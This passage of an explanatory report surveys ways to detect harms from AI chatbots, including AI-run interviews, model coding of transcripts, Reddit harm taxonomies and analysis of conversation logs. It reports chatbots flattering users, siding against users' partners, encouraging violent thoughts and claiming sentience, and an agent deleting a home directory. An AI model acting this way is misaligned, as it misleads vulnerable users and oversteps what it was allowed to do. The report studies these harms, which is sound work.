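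Distressed participants still need people to look after them. Participants in Anthropic's largest study included a Ukrainian soldier who had come close to death and a bereaved woman with nobody to confide in. If one participant in a thousand needed urgent help (an invented rate), a study of 80,000 people would include 80 such cases. The software can display a helpline, but researchers have to decide beforehand when a person should step in, and find someone who speaks the participant's language.

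### Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer in December 2025 with a test on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Claude drafted the interview plan, researchers edited it, and Claude then interviewed each participant for 10 to 15 minutes. A researcher analysed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool grouped them into themes.

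In the general group, 69 per cent mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker kept quiet when a colleague said they hated AI, and told nobody about using it. The company's usage records could not have shown this. Trust was low in both specialist groups, and in 79 per cent of the scientists' interviews, concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in research.

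Anthropic then interviewed its own users. For a week in December 2025, a pop-up invited people with personal Claude accounts at least two weeks old to take part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 interviews in 70 languages and 159 countries. The interviewer asked what people would want from AI if they could "wave a magic wand", and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Follow-up questions varied.

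Claude also coded the interviews. For several pairs of benefits and harms, it recorded whether people spoke from experience, which included seeing something happen to others, or only expected it:

| Subject | Mentioned it | From experience | As an expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | 3% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Learning | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
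| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% | 8% |

Some individual accounts resemble the case of the woman who stopped confiding in her partner. A graduate student had begun telling Claude things they couldn't tell their partner, and said it felt like "an emotional affair". A South Korean user talked to Claude more when a friendship became strained, and blamed this for losing the friend. As usual, the cause is uncertain in the second account, since the friendship was already in trouble, but the account is specific enough for an interviewer to follow up.

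People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it. Anthropic concludes that hope and fear often coexist in the same person. That is plausible, but talkative participants will mention more of everything, and the interviewer is likely to ask more about companionship once someone brings it up. Anthropic acknowledges that the order of questions may have encouraged such pairings, but notes that their strength varied between topics.

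The percentages do not measure how common these harms are, because the 80,508 people were not all asked whether they had grown dependent on AI or seen less of their friends. The question about concerns was about how AI might develop, so a person could answer it fully without mentioning their own life. A second analysis, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), acknowledges that its measures depend on what people happened to mention, and 42 per cent gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. The percentages also depend on how much of each interview is coded. Unreliability came up in 27 per cent of answers to the question about concerns, but in 37 per cent of interviews when Claude searched the whole conversation.

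The sample also leaves out many of the people most likely to describe harm. An invitation inside Claude doesn't reach people who have stopped using it, people who never used it, or the graduate student's partner. Participants told a company's product what they thought of AI, knowing that the company might publish their answers.

A separate survey by Anthropic (2026) gives some idea of how AI users differ from non-users. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Among people who used AI daily at work, 46 per cent worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, compared with 62 per cent of those who never used it at work. Only 15 per cent of all respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so an independent interviewer might hear different things from the same people.

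In March, Anthropic announced another interview study with a small group of users, on whether Claude improves their well-being over time. Its current terms allow it to analyse one person's successive interviews together. This would help detect harms that develop slowly, if the company also tries to reach people who stop using Claude between interviews.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or an AI. The interviews covered a time the students had received help with their studies and a time they had needed help but not asked for it. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers.

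Interviews typically took just under half an hour in both groups. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers 14, so the AI collected 65 per cent more text. Answers to the human interviewers were longer, at 150 characters compared with 112, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.8 for the human interviewers and 3.6 for the AI. The data are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points, so the trial doesn't show that the two are equally good.

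Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 interviewed by a person skipped any. The students who skipped may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of repeated follow-ups. Freedom to refuse is good for participants, but a study of harm could lose its most important answers. But some people may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person, and a trial about coursework can't show whether they do.

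These results probably understate what current models can do, since OpenHermes 2.5 is far weaker than the leading models. They may also understate what people can do, because the human interviewers had to type, without tone of voice or the chance to build trust. Wuttke and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI interviews were less rich than those by experts. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes the quality of their follow-up questions as still unclear.

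Participants mostly like being interviewed by AI. Nearly 98 per cent of the professionals in Anthropic's study rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, but they had no human interview to compare it with. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 95 per cent of 66 participants found the questions clear, but 38 per cent leaned towards a human interviewer, 20 per cent leaned towards the AI, and the rest leaned towards neither.

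Wuttke and colleagues compared AI interviews with an ordinary survey. They assigned 1,039 people to speak to an AI, type to it or choose between the two, and everyone who finished then answered standard questions on the same subject. Most said the conversation had captured their views better. Yet many said they would prefer the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed. Their answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, a sign of fatigue. Spoken interviews produced about twice as many words, but more people dropped out when they were required to speak.

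Only 571 people remained in the analysis. Many had dropped out, and the researchers could not match about a quarter of participants to their survey answers because they relied on people to type in an identification number. The favourable ratings come from those who finished. This matters for research on harm because people may leave when the questions become painful.

### How accurately models code interviews

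Coding 80,508 transcripts by hand at ten minutes each would take more than 13,000 hours. Models make coding at this scale practical, but researchers need to know how often the labels are wrong and in which direction.

On at least some tasks, recent models can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of 100 interview excerpts with 2,400 human judgements. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.74 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. Two rewordings of GPT-5.4's instructions lowered its score to 0.71 and 0.67. The models were rating the qualities of an answer, which is easier than noticing a theme missing from the codebook.

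Anthropic compared Claude's labels for conversations with its chatbot with those of human raters. Agreement ranged from 84 to 94 per cent and was lowest for types of emotional conversation. These percentages include agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. For a label that applied to 12 per cent of transcripts, the share that mentioned emotional dependence, 84 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.24. Anthropic's labels had other frequencies, so their kappas could be much higher.

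Even an accurate model can greatly overstate how common a rare harm is. Suppose that 1 per cent of 80,508 people, about 805, describe losing a close relationship because of AI. A model that finds 90 per cent of these accounts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other transcripts would flag about 725 real cases and 3,985 false ones. A report based on its labels would give a rate of 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. People could remove the false cases by reading the 4,710 flagged transcripts, which would take about 400 hours at five minutes each. Finding the 80 missed cases would be harder, because only about one in 940 of the remaining transcripts would contain one.

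The human check also has to be independent of the model. In Wuttke and colleagues' study, a model divided the interviews into 16,034 short passages and proposed labels, which trained researchers then checked against a codebook. Wuttke and colleagues report high agreement, but people who see a plausible label first may be inclined to accept it. In a stricter test, researchers would code a random sample before seeing the model's labels and report results separately for each language and for the most serious labels.

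Models can also leave out what makes an account unusual. For *Synthetic Interlocutors*, Søltoft, Kocksch and Munk (2024) built a chatbot that answered questions using about ten of their interviews on computer security in small Danish firms. The interviews were full of silences, evasions and half-remembered terms that showed how uneasy people felt, but the chatbot gave complete answers in the correct vocabulary. It ran on Mistral 7B, a small model now well out of date, and its task was conversation rather than coding. But the same risk arises whenever a model's summary replaces the transcript. For example, the summary "She uses a chatbot for emotional support" may be accurate and still omit that she lowered her voice when her partner came home.

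### The case against leaving interpretation to models

In *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, Beltoft and Galke (2025) argue that interpreting an interview requires a point of view that others can question, and that a language model doesn't have one. Models learn mostly from text by well-documented groups, so they may recast an unfamiliar experience as a familiar one. Outsiders can't inspect the leading commercial models, and a company may withdraw the version a study used.

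Practical experience supports some of this. *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) describes nine months of trying AI tools in research for a car company, using models from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers report serious failures of accuracy and context, and found that their work shifted from doing research to checking the AI's output. They advise against letting AI analyse data on its own. Their example of flattening comes from asking models to play imaginary customers, so it isn't direct evidence about coding real interviews.

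Some of these objections have technical answers. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of a model on their own computers, as Guven and colleagues did, which also protects confidential answers. Beltoft and Galke themselves want tools built for qualitative research rather than a ban. The software can attach the exact passage to each label, so readers can dispute the label, and it can list the accounts that fit no label. Anthropic released the transcripts of its 1,250 interviews with professionals, so others can code them differently.

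Human analysts also miss things. When two teams in England analysed the same interviews about home births, each overlooked more than a dozen of the other's findings. And in a study of 80,000 people, most of the transcripts would realistically go unread without machine coding. These are good reasons to use models to sort accounts and find passages, but weaker reasons to let them decide what the accounts mean, because one model may repeat the same mistake in every transcript, whereas human teams make different mistakes from one another.

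The problem is greater when a developer's model asks about the developer's products, codes the answers and selects the quotations, as Claude did in the study of 81,000 users. If Claude tends to mistake flattery for support, it could do so both when talking with a user and when coding that user's interview. Independent coders or another company's model would be a better check than a second pass by Claude.

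### A long survey with good follow-up questions

Anthropic's study of 81,000 users was closer to a survey, as Anthropic also calls it in its economic analysis, than to qualitative research, Anthropic's other label for it. Each person answered a standard set of questions once, in a conversation that probably lasted about 15 minutes. The follow-up questions make it better than a form with blank text boxes. For example, many people began by asking for help with email and, when the interviewer asked why, said they wanted more time with their families.

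Ethnography also depends on observing what people do, and no one observed these interviewees. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals, 65 per cent described AI mainly as a collaborator and 35 per cent as something that did tasks for them. Claude's usage records showed a nearly even split, with 47 per cent of tasks collaborative and 49 per cent automated. The two sets of figures cover different people and partly different products, but Anthropic accepts that people may also describe their use inaccurately. The hospital staff who planned radiotherapy with AI needed months of workshops and practical exercises to notice that their habits had changed. A single short interview in the first month would probably have recorded only that the tool saved time.

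Usage records would show when and for how long someone talks to Claude, but not who else is at home. AI-run interviews are better suited to finding people for human researchers to meet. The 5 per cent who spoke of emotional dependence from experience amount to about 4,000 people. Researchers could invite 40 of them to a longer interview, and ask to speak to their partners too, to learn how the dependence began and whether anyone else had noticed it.

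## Public posts and conversation logs

People also describe their experiences with AI without being asked. They complain on public forums, and they tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Researchers can search this existing text for signs of harm without recruiting anyone. Forum posts are a little like the Red Cross's community feedback in eastern Congo, except that they come only from people who choose to post.

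### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for AI harms on Reddit, which has many thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. The team, based mainly at Google, used one of the company's cheaper language models for most of the work.

The researchers first labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for the model on identifying posts about harm from AI. They applied the instructions to a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and picked the 1,000 subreddits with the largest share of such posts. After labelling another 310 posts and tightening the instructions, they ran the filter on 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept about 575,000. A post had to be at least 50 words long and refer explicitly to AI, and a worry about the future counted only if the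 writer was clearly distressed.

The model then applied a codebook with six questions: who was harmed, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how serious the author thought the harm was, and what kinds of data and AI capability were involved. It also wrote a short summary of each post. Two researchers checked 100 summaries and judged 93 per cent accurate and 96 per cent complete. The model's codes were right at least 80 per cent of the time on five of the questions, but only 67 per cent on who was using the AI, which many posts don't make clear. The figures for the codes are rough because the researchers checked only 8 to 26 posts for each question.

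Rowe and colleagues wanted the categories to come from the posts, so they gave the model no list of known harms. It extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks" from the summaries and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, then reread every post and gave it one or more labels. Two researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts and judged 89 per cent correct, although they had at first agreed on only 72 per cent of them. The computing for the whole project cost about $3,500.

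User frustration was the largest category, at 45 per cent of the posts, and many of these were routine complaints about software. Psychological distress accounted for 14 per cent.

The researchers compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 kinds of risk that experts drew from earlier research. By their own matching, the Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. A few posts mentioned these three subjects, but people on Reddit mostly write about their own lives. The posts also described harms that the MIT list has no separate category for, such as pay algorithms that delivery drivers find deceptive, and grief over AI companions that a company has withdrawn. The method is therefore a useful supplement to expert lists, though the comparison can't reveal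 harms missing from both.

### How much the filter missed

The researchers tested the filter by reading 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. They report a precision of 0.70, meaning that 70 per cent of the kept posts were about AI harm, and a recall of 0.97, meaning that the filter had kept 97 per cent of the posts about AI harm. These figures imply that 35 of the 50 kept posts and one of the 50 rejected posts were about AI harm (35/36 ≈ 0.97).

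The recall figure is too high, because the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. Each rejected post in the test therefore represents many more posts than each kept one. The single miss may stand for a fiftieth of some 5.1 million rejected posts, or up to about 100,000. Weighting the two halves of the test by their real size gives

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{0.70 \times 575{,}000}{0.70 \times 575{,}000 + 0.02 \times 5{,}125{,}000} \approx 0.80$$

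Even 0.80 is very uncertain, because it depends on a single miss among 50 rejected posts. The true rate of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 10.7 per cent, which puts recall between about 0.42 and 0.99. If the researchers had read 1,000 rejected posts and found misses at the same rate, the range for recall would have narrowed to roughly 0.72 to 0.87.

The precision figure also affects the totals. If 30 per cent of the kept posts are not about AI harm, that is about 170,000 posts. Rowe and colleagues expected the later sorting to remove them, but only 21,629 posts were labelled "Other". Most of the rest presumably went into loose categories such as user frustration. The totals are accurate enough to show that one kind of complaint is far more common than another, but small differences between categories mean little.

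### Three trends and the loss of a companion

Rowe and colleagues picked out three growing subjects, including AI agents and exaggerated claims for AI. Posts about agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Complaints about exaggerated claims took up a steadily larger share of the posts, and many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI without explaining how.

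Some of the overall growth may come from how the researchers chose the subreddits. They selected ones where AI harm was a common subject in May and June 2026, at the end of the period, so they could have missed subreddits where it was a dominant subject in early 2025 but later faded.

The third subject, grief over AI companions that had disappeared or changed, accounted for about 8,500 posts, or 1.5 per cent of the total. The weekly count jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many people had grown fond of. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests, and the count jumped again when the company retired it for good in February 2026. Smaller rises coincided with changes at Character.AI, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models the following spring.

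The posts describe different kinds of loss. One person thanked a model for six months of companionship and wrote that their grief "lives in a little corner of my heart". Another had never wanted an AI friend but missed the old model's tone, which had made it feel safe to experiment. (Rowe and colleagues paraphrased every post to protect its author, so these are not the exact words.) The first post sounds like a bereavement and the second more like a complaint about a product, although losing a place where you felt safe may also be a setback. The subcategory combines the two, so the figure of 8,500 can't be read as the number of people grieving.

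The evidence about cause is unusually good. Most experiential harms develop gradually, but these losses happened on known dates, and posts increased when the models became unavailable. The evidence about scale is weak, because one person can post many times and most users never post. More than half the posts came from three subreddits, one of them devoted to complaints about ChatGPT. The weekly counts also can't show how long anyone grieved. People may stop posting because they feel better or because everyone on the forum has already heard about their loss.

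Rowe and colleagues point out that the effects were visible in the data within days, much sooner than in incident databases. But they analysed the posts afterwards, with categories that drew on all 18 months, so they haven't shown that a live system would have detected a new kind of grief in its first week. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests without needing such a system, which would be more valuable for harms that nobody campaigns about. For AI companions, the researchers recommend advance notice, gradual withdrawal and chat histories that users can keep.

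### Why weakened relationships have no category

None of the 47 subcategory names refers to weakened ties between people or lost trust in others, and the definitions in the paper's appendix barely mention them. "Social isolation" appears only in the definition of AI addiction, as something users suffer "when separated from the AI". The woman who stopped telling her partner about her days became isolated while using the chatbot, rather than when separated from it. The definitions mention erosion of trust only in connection with digital media and democratic institutions.

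Some Reddit users do report such harms. In one of the example posts, someone struggling with porn addiction writes that an AI image-editing feature is causing "marital issues" with their partner. The paper lists the post under deepfakes, which is a reasonable description of the technology, but counting posts by category would miss the marital problems.

Several features of the study could have kept relationships out of the taxonomy. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70 per cent of the posts concern harm to the author, so there are fewer accounts from partners and friends. The researchers also left out comments because they could see only some of them. If a post about a husband's chatbot use drew twenty replies from people whose husbands did the same, the study would have counted one post. The model also sorted only the 20,000 most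 common of the 43,000 phrases. "Husband prefers chatbot" and "stopped talking to my sister" might each be too rare to be included, even if similar phrases were common together.

Two other choices may have mattered more. The researchers told the model to define each subcategory partly by its mechanism, such as a technical failure or some other trigger. This works much better for a leaked password than for a relationship that cools over six months. They also favoured subreddits with a high share of posts about AI harm, but a man worried about his wife's chatbot may well post in a relationship forum, among thousands of posts on other subjects.

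These explanations are easy to test. A researcher could search the 575,000 summaries for partners, friends and relatives, then run the same filter on relationship forums. At the project's rates, filtering another million posts would cost about $460. If accounts of weakened relationships were rare there too, the researcher could reasonably conclude that people seldom write about them in public.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

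Some people confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents had noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to her job search. Interviews with everyone close to her would not have revealed what her conversation log contained.

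Logs also preserve what the chatbot wrote. This helps with flattery, which interviews tend to miss.

Reading logs by hand is intrusive, and there are far too many to read this way. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. One person who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

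AI companies therefore use language models to do most of the reading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 in four steps:

1. A small model discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rates the rest from "none" to "severe" on each problem of interest.
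3. The larger model describes what the user and the chatbot did in the conversations it has flagged.
4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone exactly.

The researchers see the counts and the group summaries, and read a conversation only if the user has given permission.

Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those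 about software. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and users decided to end relationships on that basis.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720, users had taken on false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018 per cent, about 270, users typically regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, often reacting with "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

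False alarms could instead make the rates too high, and the published checks do little to rule this out. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average, as did those in which users had already taken on false beliefs. Approval was below average only in conversations where users had made judgments or taken actions they came to regret. A company that used these ratings to judge its chatbot would therefore count some harmful conversations as successes.

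### OpenAI's weekly rates

The first three columns of this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column multiplies the shares by 800 million, the approximate number of weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
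| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

The first two rows describe people's state, which may have been unrelated to ChatGPT. The third is closest to the woman's case, since OpenAI was looking for attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, but it counts only possible signs in what people typed. The same person can appear in more than one row and in many weeks, so multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total.

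OpenAI warns that these signals are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly change the results. It explains that catching more genuine cases means accepting more false alarms, but doesn't say how many of either to expect. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for harmful conversations about self-harm, and their software counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. One of the 2025 entries was based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so a company's published estimate can sharply increase the count.

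OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent in these areas. This figure measures ChatGPT's replies against OpenAI's own standards and doesn't show whether anyone recovered or saw more of their friends. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. These estimates also differ from scores on OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests are deliberately hard, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

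### Newer figures and donated logs

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. About 6 per cent asked for personal guidance, and 12 per cent of those concerned relationships. Claude was flattering in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations but in 25 per cent of those about relationships, often by agreeing that the other person was in the wrong. Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was flattering about half as often in tests on relationship guidance, though other changes to the model may have contributed. The study is still a good example of how logs can help developers identify a particular behaviour and try to change it.

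Figures on younger users are only starting to appear. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

Researchers outside the companies can ask people to donate their logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through a support group, which removed identifying details. A model labelled the messages with 28 codes. Its agreement with the researchers (kappa 0.57) was close to their agreement with one another (0.61).

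The chatbots flattered users in more than 80 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest. When users described violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The sample included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, so we can't tell from it how often chatbots write the same things to people who come to no harm.

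Researchers can check donated logs against the donor's life, which they can't do with 1.5 million anonymous conversations. Journalists had confirmed some of the events in these logs, and in a separate study the team interviewed many of the same people, whose accounts matched what they had typed. Researchers can also use donated logs to test newer products. *DelusionEval* (2026) used logs from 18 people to build 677 conversation histories and found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals.

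### What happens outside the chat

A conversation log doesn't record what happens after the chat. It can show that a woman asked for help with a message to her partner, but not whether she sent it, how her partner reacted, or whether the couple talked that evening. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked if they hadn't asked Claude.

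Sharma and colleagues also had to judge each conversation on its own because of privacy restrictions. A woman who talks to a chatbot every evening for six months has about 180 conversations. Each might be harmless, and a change in her over those months would be visible only to someone who could read them in order. A company could link the conversations, but it would then have a detailed record of her private life, which many users would reasonably object to.

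Conversation logs leave out people who never typed anything, such as a user's partner, a friend who received an apology written by a chatbot, or a patient whose pharmacist has stopped double-checking. Forum posts can include some of them, since anyone can write one, but researchers can't easily ask the author follow-up questions. Rowe and colleagues did not treat public posting as consent to research, and they are releasing only summaries of the posts. Morrin and colleagues likewise keep the written reports they studied private and share coded data only under an agreement. These precautions are sensible, but they make it hard for outsiders to check how well a label fits the original account. Outsiders usually can't check even a sample of company logs.

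Anthropic suggests using its AI-run interviews to follow up with users after they receive guidance. These interviews would help show what users did next, but would still leave out their partners.

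## Combining accounts from many places

A company that used several of these methods would soon have interviews from one country, forum posts from another and counts from its own logs. Its researchers may want to combine them to find every way the product affects people, or to estimate how common each experience is. To find the full range of experiences, they should look in places that differ as much as possible, because the first account of a chatbot coming between two sisters adds more than the fiftieth about a husband and wife. Estimating how common an experience is requires a defined population, a sample that represents it and the same question for everyone. Company logs can't provide this on their own because they cover only active users.

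### Why mentions can double while harm stays the same

The number of times a harm comes up in an organisation's records depends on four things:

$$\text{mentions} = \text{people reached} \times \text{prevalence} \times \text{chance of telling} \times \text{chance of being recorded}$$

Suppose a family helpline talks to 50,000 people a year, and 2 per cent of them have lost touch with someone close because of a chatbot (all numbers here are invented). If one in ten of those 1,000 people mentions it, and staff write down half of what they hear, the records will contain 50 mentions. The next year there are 100. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

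| What changed | People reached | Prevalence | Chance of telling | Chance of being recorded | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50,000 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| The helpline took more calls | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 100 |
| A television programme covered the subject | 50,000 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Staff got a form with a box for chatbots | 50,000 | 2% | 10% | 100% | 100 |
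| The harm became more common | 50,000 | 4% | 10% | 50% | 100 |

The helpline can easily check the first explanation against its call count. The others are harder to tell apart. One way to do so is to ask a few hundred randomly chosen callers about chatbots each year. This gives an estimate of prevalence among callers that depends much less on who raises the subject themselves.

Drug regulators have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects, but its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns against using them to estimate how often side effects occur, partly because publicity affects how many people report. FDA also receives duplicates when a patient and the manufacturer both report the same event, and the formula above does not correct for these duplicates.

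*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5 to 10 per cent of drug reactions. Even within that range, 100 reports could represent anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 cases. The number of reports in the European database has also grown, apparently because consumers reported more non-serious reactions after the law changed in 2012. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought that medicines were becoming more dangerous.

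Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when one year is compared with the next. This holds in the formula if the last two terms don't change, since twice as many mentions per person reached then means twice the prevalence. But for experiential harms from AI, the chance of telling probably changes, because news stories about chatbots and marriages give more people the words to describe what happened to them.

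### A shared codebook with room for local codes

Researchers in different places can't compare their findings if they use the same label for different things. In studies of care for diabetes and high blood pressure, for example, "education" sometimes means training nurses and sometimes means teaching patients. *Development of a Qualitative Data Analysis Codebook for Arterial Hypertension and Type-2-Diabetes* (Zavrnik, Stojnić and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams in Cambodia, Slovenia and Belgium tried to solve this problem. The teams held 84 interviews and 29 focus groups, and each built its own codebook with up to four levels of detail. They then met online to merge the three codebooks.

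The common codebook has nine broad themes and 39 narrower ones. It leaves out most of the codes from the two most detailed levels of the national codebooks, because they made sense in only one country. Under financing, the Cambodian codebook had "donor-dependence", the Belgian one "corporatism" and the Slovenian one two kinds of health insurance. Researchers can use the common codebook to compare how patients pay for care in all three countries, but they would not learn from it alone that Cambodian clinics worry about foreign donors.

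Keeping local codes alongside the shared ones works better. *I am the master key that opens and locks*, a study of women's and girls' power over reproductive decisions, used one codebook for all sites and added separate codes for themes that arose in only one. A study of chatbots could do the same, with a shared code for "stopped confiding in someone close" and local codes for whom people would normally confide in, such as a priest in one town and a grandmother in another.

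Coders also have to use the labels the same way. *Many Cooks in the Kitchen* (Suchman, Gitome and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams in Kenya, Uganda, Malawi and Nigeria coded 241 interviews about contraception. Each team first coded a whole transcript together in a series of two-hour video calls, with American colleagues joining to keep the countries consistent. Team members then coded another transcript in pairs and compared their choices. Editing the codebook and agreeing on how to use it took two to four months per country.

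For an urgent problem, a rough shared list of a dozen codes in the first week would be more useful than a perfect codebook in the third month. A single codebook in eastern Congo let analysts turn 1,000 to 3,000 comments at a time into a report, according to *Progressive Development of a New Tool for Rapid Thematic Analysis*. Zabré (2026), in *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, argues that the current Ebola outbreak in Congo went unrecognised for ten days because nobody put the available signals together. Between the first alert on 5 May and laboratory confirmation on 15 May, separate monitoring systems had picked up a surge of patients, deaths among health workers and movement across the Ugandan border. However, Zabré is promoting a system for combining such signals, and laboratories first tested for a different strain, which may explain part of the delay.

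Once the codes match, researchers can put the findings in the matrix that rapid studies use, with a row for each site instead of each participant. Each cell should refer back to the original accounts. An empty cell could mean that interviewers never asked or that they asked and heard nothing, so researchers should record which. They should also avoid counting the cells, because a theme that appears at five of six sites may affect one person at each of those five and hundreds at a seventh site that nobody visited.

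The matrix separates events that were connected in a person's life. If a man lost his job, began talking to a chatbot at night and then fell out with his brother, his story is spread across three columns. A reader who looks down one column at a time won't see that the job loss came first. A simple way to reduce this problem is to keep a few complete stories from each site with the matrix.

### Evidence synthesis and how far to trust a finding

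Researchers can combine published studies in a qualitative evidence synthesis, which is a systematic review of qualitative research. They search for every relevant study, extract the results and work out findings that hold across several studies. They also have to check whether any studies share participants, as the two papers on AI romances appear to.

The most established way to judge the resulting findings is GRADE-CERQual, short for Confidence in the Evidence from Reviews of Qualitative research. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, define confidence as how far a finding is a reasonable representation of the thing it describes. Reviewers judge each finding separately on four components:

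| Component | What reviewers ask | A possible concern in research on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Methodological limitations | Are there problems in how researchers designed or carried out the studies? | Interviewers named the chatbot before participants did |
| Coherence | How well does the finding fit the data? | Some users describe the opposite experience |
| Adequacy | Are the data rich and plentiful enough? | Two studies give it a sentence each |
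| Relevance | Do the data apply to the people and setting in question? | Every participant came from one online forum |

In the second paper of the series, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to reach an overall rating. Every finding starts at "high" confidence, and reviewers can lower it to "moderate", "low" or "very low". They normally lower it by at least one level for each serious concern, and may also lower it for several smaller ones. At least two people should discuss each rating and write down their reasons. They should not score the components numerically, because scores would look more precise than the judgements are. They should also avoid lowering a rating twice for the same weakness.

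For example, reviewers studying the mistreatment of women in childbirth had high confidence in the finding that health workers had used physical force, such as slapping or pinching. Fifteen studies from ten countries supported it, although their methods had moderate weaknesses. The reviewers had very low confidence in the finding that staff had restrained women with bed restraints and mouth gags, because it came from only two studies, in Tanzania and Brazil, with few details.

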